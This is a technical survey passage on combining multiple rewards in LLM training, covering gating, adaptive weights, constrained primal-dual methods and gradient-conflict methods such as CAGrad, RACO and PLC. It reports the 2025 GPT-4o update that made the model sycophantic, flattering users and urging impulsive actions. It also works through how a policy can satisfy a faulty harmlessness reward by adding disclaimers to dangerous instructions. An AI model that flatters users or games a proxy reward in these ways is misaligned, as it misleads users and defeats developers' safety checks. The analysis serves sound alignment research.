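The second theorem gives the opposite result to the first. In the two-reward model, if the primary reward is the anchor, $\eta < 1$ and $\rho > 0$, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the serious attempt to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability. This holds for every $\lambda > 0$. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive, even on prompts where nothing else succeeds, which is where small weights fail.

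The theorem protects the anchor but not the true reward. In the earlier case with $\rho = 0.1$, gating would select the serious attempt (true reward 0.18) over the guess (0.19). This loss is small, but it grows as people value the auxiliary quality more.

On the 4-billion-parameter model with the brevity reward, gating reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum and 0.634 for training on correctness alone. Its answers were 44% shorter than those from correctness alone but somewhat less accurate, though the loss in accuracy was far smaller than under any other rule that used the brevity reward. Results were similar in programming, where the auxiliary reward was for fast code. The plain sum lowered pass@4 from the starting model's 0.459 to 0.350, while gating raised it to 0.595 and produced slightly faster programs than correctness alone.

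Brevity was more expensive on two Llama models. Training on correctness alone reached 77% accuracy on both, but gating reached only 66% and 63%.

Choosing the anchor by drift is less convincing than the gate. This method selected correctness in every test, but the researchers already knew that correctness was the main goal. They acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A reward for something the starting model already does, such as greeting the user politely, would probably cause even less drift than the correctness reward. A developer who knows which goal matters most can skip this step and avoid the extra training runs.

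Li and colleagues also say that the method assumes a single primary goal, and that their theorems cover only two rewards, each either 0 or 1. These limits restrict its use for helpfulness and harmlessness, because people may consider neither goal secondary to the other, and a Bradley–Terry score has no natural point at which a response counts as harmless enough.

### Partial credit can reopen the problem

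One older, simpler form of gating gives the length reward only to correct answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with GDPO, AIME accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 53.1% when any short answer earned the reward, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight of the ungated length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected overlong answers, whereas changing the weight of the gated reward had a steady, predictable effect.

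*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a gate for a search agent whose answers can be partly right. If $F_1$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the answer matches the correct one, the reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{sum of auxiliary rewards})$$

The gate gives completely wrong answers no reward, but it doesn't ensure that better answers always score higher. An answer with $F_1 = 0.6$ and auxiliary rewards totalling 1 scores 0.99, while one with $F_1 = 0.8$ and no auxiliary rewards scores 0.8.

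Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) address this kind of reversal in *CONCUR*. They also point out that once every response in a group has the highest possible primary reward, only the auxiliary rewards separate them. Their method standardises each gated auxiliary reward within the group, then replaces the results with the closest scores that meet two conditions: a response with a higher primary reward can't get a lower auxiliary score, and all responses with the highest possible primary reward get the same auxiliary score. Another version drops the second condition for auxiliary rewards that mostly rank responses in the same order as the primary reward. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing, both versions scored higher on average than the alternatives, including using no auxiliary rewards.

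### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but adjust the weights as training proceeds. For each reward $i$, they track a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the mean of the averages and $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, they compute

$$U_i = \underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)}_{\text{lagging}}\;\underbrace{\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)}_{\text{unstable}}\;\underbrace{\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)}_{\text{not improving}}$$

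and set the weights in proportion to $U_i$, with an average of 1.

Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.2, format and length each average 0.9, and these averages haven't changed recently. With the default settings ($k_s = 5$, $\lambda = 1$), accuracy gets a weight of 2.73 and the others get 0.14 each. A short, well-formatted, wrong answer then gets a total reward of 0.27 instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on format and length gets 2.73 instead of 1.

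On three sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B had these average scores:

| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on rewards that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights raised accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7 but lowered the unweighted mean of the three criteria from 75.4 to 66.8, so they would be a step backwards if that mean were the true reward. If format and length instead split the remaining weight equally after accuracy is given its share, adaptive weights beat equal weights only when accuracy has more than about 51% of the total, and beat the simpler method in the third row only when accuracy has more than about 73%. Most people who want a mathematics problem solved would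 probably give accuracy well over 73%, but that is a judgment about the task and doesn't follow from the rewards.

The method had less of a trade-off in other settings. For answers with citations, it raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.0 to 59.1 on Qwen3-4B and from 59.2 to 75.6 on a Llama model. It gained less than one point when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

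The formula gives more weight to a reward that lags behind. That works when the hardest reward is also the most important, as accuracy was here, but it could backfire with the reward for negative answers. Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model started with 4.8% correct answers and 0.5% negative ones, and at those rates the formula would give negative answers about three times the weight of correctness. Yuan and colleagues let the developer multiply each $U_i$ by a fixed priority, which could prevent this, but the developer would have to know which reward to distrust.

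### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update days later, on April 28.

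OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a reward can weaken the influence of the others even if the developer doesn't change them, because the new reward takes a share of the total. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

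The OpenAI case is weaker evidence than the experiments. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and didn't publish the weights or results from training without the new signal. The case also differs from the two-reward model because a reward that favours agreeable answers partly measures the wrong thing, whereas the brevity reward measured brevity correctly.

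OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so this check could easily share the reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measurements look good.

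## Constraints and gradient methods for conflicting objectives

When training adds rewards together, a large enough gain in one can offset any loss in another. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum for some rewards and maximising the rest. Alternatively, they can keep the reward weights but change the direction of each training step so that progress on one objective harms the others less.

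### A floor under a reward

Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose harmlessness reward averages at least $b$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{help}}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{harm}}] \ge b$$

where a higher $r_{\text{harm}}$ means a less harmful response. The usual method introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and combines everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

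$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_{\text{help}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{harm}} - b)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Primal–dual training looks for the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier that minimises it, by alternating two updates:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy on $r_{\text{help}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{harm}}$, with the KL penalty.
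2. Measure the policy's average harmlessness and replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\; \lambda - \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{harm}}] - b)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

The multiplier acts as a weight on harmlessness that training adjusts automatically, raising it while the policy is below the floor and lowering it while the policy is above.

We adapt a small example from *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026). A policy can give a risky answer with a helpfulness of 1 or a safe answer with a helpfulness of 0. The answers' harmlessness scores, measured from the floor, are −0.7 and 0.3 respectively, so the policy may give the risky answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives the risky answer exactly 30% of the time, and $\beta = 0.05$.

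Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the developer can find the exact best policy for each $\lambda$. At first the policy gives the risky answer almost every time, so each update raises $\lambda$ by about 0.21. After four updates $\lambda$ is 0.84, and the policy still gives the risky answer 91% of the time. The next update takes $\lambda$ to 1.02 and cuts the risky answer to 21%, which is lower than necessary, so $\lambda$ falls again. It settles at 1, where both answers have the same combined reward and the policy gives the risky answer 30% of the time.

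Every value of $\lambda$ gives a weighted sum, so the method can fail where weighted sums fail. Suppose the second reward must be at least 0.3 and the system must always give the same response. Of the earlier responses A, B and C, it should choose the compromise, C, but training would switch between A and B.

### The 2023 methods

Safe RLHF applied this method to language models. It trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a threshold. Three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful, according to human evaluators.

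*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) used multipliers for nearly the opposite purpose. It found that each reward model in a combination stops being a useful guide above a score that depends on how the rewards correlate. It therefore used constraints to stop training from pushing any reward past its useful range.

### Why the last policy may not settle

Finding the best policy for every $\lambda$ would take far too much compute with a language model, so Safe RLHF and similar methods take a few gradient steps on the policy and then change $\lambda$. The policy therefore lags behind, and $\lambda$ keeps changing in the meantime and can overshoot.

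Two objectives conflict completely in a game with payoff $xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to raise the payoff and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. The balance point is (0, 0). If both players start at (1, 0) and take gradient steps of size 0.5 at the same time, they move to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1). Each step multiplies their distance from the balance point by 1.12, so they spiral outwards, and smaller steps only slow the spiral. Li, Ju and Shroff point out that standard theory often covers only the average of all the policies visited, whereas developers deploy the last one.

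An optimistic update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

which adds the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next change. In the $xy$ game, the players are then 0.4 from the balance point after eight steps, compared with 2.4 for ordinary updates. In the full algorithm, the policy and the multiplier each take a provisional step. Each then goes back and takes its real step in response to the other's provisional value.

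The main theorem states that the last policy and multiplier converge to the best ones, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. It assumes suitable step sizes and the following conditions:

- Some policy exceeds every floor by a fixed margin.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability.
- The policy can be any probability distribution, and each update is exact.

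A corollary for neural networks replaces the last condition with limits on the error of each update and on how sharply the policy changes with its parameters. Training then reaches only a neighbourhood of the best policy, and the size of that neighbourhood depends partly on the minimum probability. This guarantee may be very weak for language models, because any particular long response is so improbable.

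The $xy$ game also exaggerates the problem because it lacks a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back and dampens the swings. In the two-answer example, ordinary updates did not converge with step sizes of 0.6, but optimistic ones did. A standard stability calculation shows that, near the solution, ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge if both step sizes were below about 0.24.

The language-model experiment has the same limitation. Li, Ju and Shroff trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, deliberately using step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. They applied the optimistic formula only to the multiplier and measured the results with proxy reward models. The experiment shows that the method can handle large step sizes, but not that it beats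 well-tuned ordinary training. The method also might not prevent the lock-in described earlier, in which a constrained model learned to guess and never recovered.

### Floors on win rates

A floor of 0.8 on a Bradley–Terry reward means little by itself, because the reward has no natural zero. Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), the method of Agnihotri and colleagues, sets the floor on a win rate instead:

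$$\max_\pi\; P_{\text{help}}(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{harm}}(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the responses in the comparison data, $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and $P_{\text{harm}}(\pi\succ\mu)$ is how often people would judge $\pi$'s response less harmful than $\mu$'s. A floor of 0.6 means that people would judge $\pi$'s response less harmful at least 60% of the time. The method assumes no underlying reward function, and its solution has the usual exponential form with win rates in place of rewards.

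If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate is an average of $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. Because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, the win rate depends on how often a policy loses but hardly on how badly. Suppose the competing response always has a harmlessness reward of 0. A policy that always scores 1 wins 73% of the time. Another that scores 2 in 95% of cases and −18 in the rest has the same average reward but wins 84% of the time. A win-rate floor of 80% would reject the steady policy and accept the occasionally disastrous one.

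MOPO learns from a fixed dataset, so its estimates of win rates contain errors. It therefore applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data against the policy within a set KL distance. The developer doesn't have to choose $b$ directly, because at regular intervals the algorithm resets it to a fixed fraction of an earlier policy's level and makes that policy the new reference. These resets weaken the constraint. If the fraction were 0.9 and the policy were exactly at the floor each time, five resets would lower a floor of 60% to 35%.

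Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on models ranging from phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B. On phi-1.5, the main version of MOPO had normalised rewards of 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness. The best alternative, PARM, had 0.28 and 0.24, and both differences were within one standard deviation. PARM did better on faithfulness in both summarisation tests. MOPO's lead was clearer on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, where it had 0.53 and 0.51 against PARM's 0.45 and 0.48. Reward models produced all of these scores.

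In another test, the researchers set upper and lower limits on the average length of responses, and the average stayed within them. Individual responses could still be too long or too short.

### A floor on a faulty reward model

Meeting a floor on a learned reward doesn't guarantee meeting it on the true one. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways, and the harmlessness model mistakes a disclaimer for safety:

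| Response | Helpfulness | Learned harmlessness | True harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful general advice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dangerous instructions with a disclaimer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The developer requires an average harmlessness of 0.8, and we can ignore the KL penalty. The best policy under the learned rewards adds the disclaimer in eight cases out of nine. Its learned harmlessness is exactly 0.8, but its true harmlessness is 0.09. The constraint looks satisfied throughout, so the shortfall can't be detected from $\lambda$.

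This floor would be unsafe even with a perfect harmlessness model, because it constrains only the average score. The best policy would give careful advice eight times out of nine and dangerous instructions the rest of the time, which still averages 0.8. The softer "and" described earlier applies to each response rather than to the average.

If the reward model overrates the trained policy's responses by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the true average is at least $b - \varepsilon$, so the developer can compensate by raising the floor by $\varepsilon$. The coverage bound given earlier is one upper limit on $\varepsilon$. The developer also has to set the zero point. Safe RLHF asked annotators whether each response was safe, as well as which was better, so that a cost of zero marked the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

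### Conflicting gradients

Gradient methods operate on individual training steps. Let $L_1(\theta)$ and $L_2(\theta)$ be the training losses for two objectives, with model parameters $\theta$ and gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. A small step against either gradient lowers the corresponding loss. The gradients conflict when $g_1\cdot g_2 < 0$, because a small step against one gradient then raises the other loss.

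Suppose the model has only two parameters, the gradients are $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, and the weights are equal. The weighted gradient is

$$g_0 = \tfrac12 g_1 + \tfrac12 g_2 = (1.5,\ 0.5)$$

A step of size $\eta$ against $g_0$ changes each loss by about $-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_0$. It lowers $L_1$ by $6\eta$ but raises $L_2$ by $\eta$. A step against $(1, 2)$ would lower $L_1$ by $4\eta$ and $L_2$ by $\eta$. The weighted step harms the second objective because $g_1$ is larger, even though a step that improves both objectives exists.

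A point is Pareto-critical if, to first order, no direction lowers every loss at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For example, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ cancel with weights of two thirds and one third.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from 2021, considers all steps within a distance $c\lVert g_0\rVert$ of the weighted step and chooses the one that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. In the example with $c = 0.5$, it steps against $(0.94, 1.06)$, which lowers $L_1$ by about $3.8\eta$ and $L_2$ by $0.12\eta$. With $c = 0.4$, no step within the allowed distance improves both objectives, and $L_2$ still rises slightly.

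### RACO and the clipped correction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt CAGrad to language models. Their method, RACO, uses no reward models. It needs preference pairs labelled for each objective and gives each objective its own direct preference optimisation loss. Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each loss, and the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ from the user's weights.
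2. Find the CAGrad correction, which is a mixture $\sum_i p_i g_i$ with coefficients $p_i$ that sum to one.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds the user's weight, so that $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
4. Rescale the clipped mixture to length $c\lVert g_0\rVert$, add it to $g_0$, and step against the result.

The clipping in the third step is there because CAGrad protects whichever objective gains least, even if the user barely cares about it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first objective 69% of the correction, which then points partly against the weighted gradient. Clipping reduces that coefficient to 0.05, and the correction then points almost the same way as the weighted gradient. The losses in this example are:

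| Method | $L_1$ (weight 0.05) | $L_2$ (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted gradient, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

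Only unclipped CAGrad improves both objectives in its first step. With clipping, the step no longer improves both, but it reduces the weighted loss faster. Much of that speed comes from its length, because the clipped step is nearly twice as long as the plain weighted one. A weighted step of the same length would also have reached 0.39.

Clipping also fails when CAGrad puts the whole correction on one objective, because the algorithm reduces that objective's coefficient but then rescales the mixture to the same length. The most extreme over-correction therefore remains unchanged, however small the user's weight on that objective.

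### What RACO's theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 assumes that each loss has a gradient that changes at a limited rate, with constant $\ell_i$, and that the step size satisfies $\eta \le 1/\sum_i w_i\ell_i$. With $L_w = \sum_i w_i L_i$ and any $c$ below 1, it states that after $T$ steps

$$\min_{t<T}\,\lVert\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

and that any point where training settles is a critical point of $L_w$, and hence Pareto-critical. The correction is always shorter than $g_0$, so it can't reverse the step. Each step therefore lowers the weighted loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1-c^2)\lVert\nabla L_w\rVert^2$, and the loss can't fall below zero. Under this bound, halving the size of the gradient takes four times as many steps.

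Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss is the case $c = 0$, so it has the same guarantee. A positive $c$ makes the bound worse, by a factor of 1.2 at $c = 0.4$ and 2.8 at $c = 0.8$. The theorem shows that the correction does no lasting harm to the weighted objective, but it doesn't show that RACO reaches a better trade-off than a weighted sum. Any advantage must come from the path training takes, where it stops, or which of several critical points it reaches.

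Theorem 3.2 shows that, for two objectives and a step size strictly below the same limit, the guaranteed fall in weighted loss at each step is at least as large with clipped CAGrad as with unclipped CAGrad. It is strictly larger if the gradients are not parallel, both correction coefficients are positive, and the coefficients differ from the user's weights. The theorem does not compare clipped CAGrad with the plain weighted gradient.

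Both proofs use exact gradients of the full training loss, but the algorithm estimates them from small batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they have no result on how much preference data would be enough to recover the trade-off people want.

### RACO in practice

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. The shorter summary always counted as more concise. The two objectives conflicted on 60% of the 92,858 examples, where the summary preferred for quality was the longer one. The researchers measured how strongly each trained model favoured the preferred summary in held-out pairs. With unequal weights, the two alternative methods generally improved the objective with more weight at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both.

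When the objectives disagree on a pair, this measure gives scores for quality and conciseness that sum to one, so a gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Any joint improvement must therefore come from pairs on which the objectives agree. Such improvement is useful, because a weighted method may neglect those pairs, but it doesn't resolve the disagreements.

A safety experiment used instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the two alternatives, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and 47% to 71% with equal weights. With a weight of 0.2, it lost to some alternatives, winning as few as 43% of comparisons. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 or 166 prompts, so results within a few points of 50% are weak evidence that either method is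 better. Chen and colleagues also chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Accepting temporary losses

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that balance conflicting gradients can get stuck because reaching a better policy may require one objective to get worse temporarily. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for this decline when the other objectives improve.

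For each token, the algorithm estimates an advantage $A^k$ for every objective $k$, meaning how much better the token is than expected. If $A^k$ is negative and the weighted advantage of the other objectives, $S^{-k}$, is positive, the algorithm multiplies the loss by

$$m^k = \frac{2}{1+e^{\,S^{-k}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature set by the developer. Suppose two objectives have equal weights, their advantages are 1 and −1.2, and $\tau = 0.5$. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.1, so training would discourage the token. PLC multiplies the loss by 0.24, which makes the sum 0.36, and training encourages the token.

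The multiplier depends on the size of the gain but not the loss. If helpfulness has an advantage of 3 and harmlessness has one of −10, the weighted sum is −3.5. PLC shrinks the loss almost to nothing and gets a total of about 1.5, so it would reinforce a very harmful response because the response was also very helpful. With only two objectives, helpfulness alone makes up the "coalition" that overrides harmlessness.

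Tan and colleagues prove that PLC's update is still nonzero where the weighted gradients of the gaining and losing objectives cancel. But these gradients also cancel at a genuine optimum. Wherever the weighted gradients sum to zero, the possible gain to the other objectives from sacrificing objective $k$ equals $w_k\lVert\nabla J_k\rVert$, where $J_k$ is objective $k$'s expected reward. This is positive whenever objective $k$ could still improve on its own, so a Pareto-optimal policy with a real trade-off can count as a trap by the paper's definition. The proof that leaving the trap helps assumes that the weighted reward curves upwards in the direction of the step, which is false at a true maximum. The convergence theorem assumes that the advantages go to zero near the solution, which removes the leniency.

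The experiments are more encouraging. On Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge gave PLC an average of 7.49 out of 10, compared with 7.03 for a method that seeks steps good for every objective. Results varied irregularly with the temperature $\tau$. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the two rewards summed to 2.72 at $\tau = 0.05$, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. Tan and colleagues note that PLC is only as reliable as its reward models.

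### Why a Pareto-critical point may be a bad one

Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-critical when the losses are smooth and the parameters are unrestricted, but not every Pareto-critical point is Pareto-optimal. If one objective's gradient is zero, no small step can improve that objective, so the point is Pareto-critical however badly the model does on everything else. For example, a model that gives the shortest possible answer to every question is at a Pareto-critical point because its brevity can't improve, even though another model might be just as brief and more often correct.

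Even when every critical point is optimal, there may be many of them. Suppose a model has one parameter and the losses are $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = (\theta-1)^2$. Every value from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. If a method only takes steps that improve both losses, it ends at 1 when it starts from 2 and at 0 when it starts from −1, so the result depends on the starting point. Minimising the weighted loss gives $\theta = w_2$, so the developer can choose the result by setting the weights.

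These definitions, like Pareto optimality among reward models, concern the training losses and not what people want. In the summarisation experiment, for example, the conciseness loss is lower for any shorter summary, even one that leaves out the main point.

### What the developer has to choose

| Method | Developer's choices | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|
| Floors on rewards, optimistic updates | Primary objective, a floor for each other objective, $\beta$ | Convergence to the best policy that meets the floors, as the reward models measure them |
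| MOPO | Primary objective, the fraction of earlier performance to keep, $\tau$ | The solution for fixed floors, but not convergence of the full algorithm |
| RACO | A weight for each objective, $c$ | Convergence to a critical point of the weighted loss |
| PLC | A weight for each objective, $\tau$ | Convergence if advantages fade to zero |

Floors suit goals with a recognisable minimum standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. They require the developer to decide which objective is primary, and they do not reward improvement beyond the minimum. Weights suit goals where more is always better, but a weight of 0.8 in RACO applies to a training loss. Like a weight on a learned reward, it does not show how much of one goal is being traded for another.

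A developer who uses floors can check afterwards how much of one objective is being traded for another. Raising the floor by a small amount lowers the best achievable value of the primary objective, including its KL penalty, by about $\lambda$ times that amount, where $\lambda$ is the constraint's multiplier at the solution. In the two-answer example, $\lambda$ is 1. If raising a floor on harmlessness lowered helpfulness at a rate of 20 units per unit of harmlessness, the developer could ask people whether they would accept that trade, and move the floor if they wouldn't.
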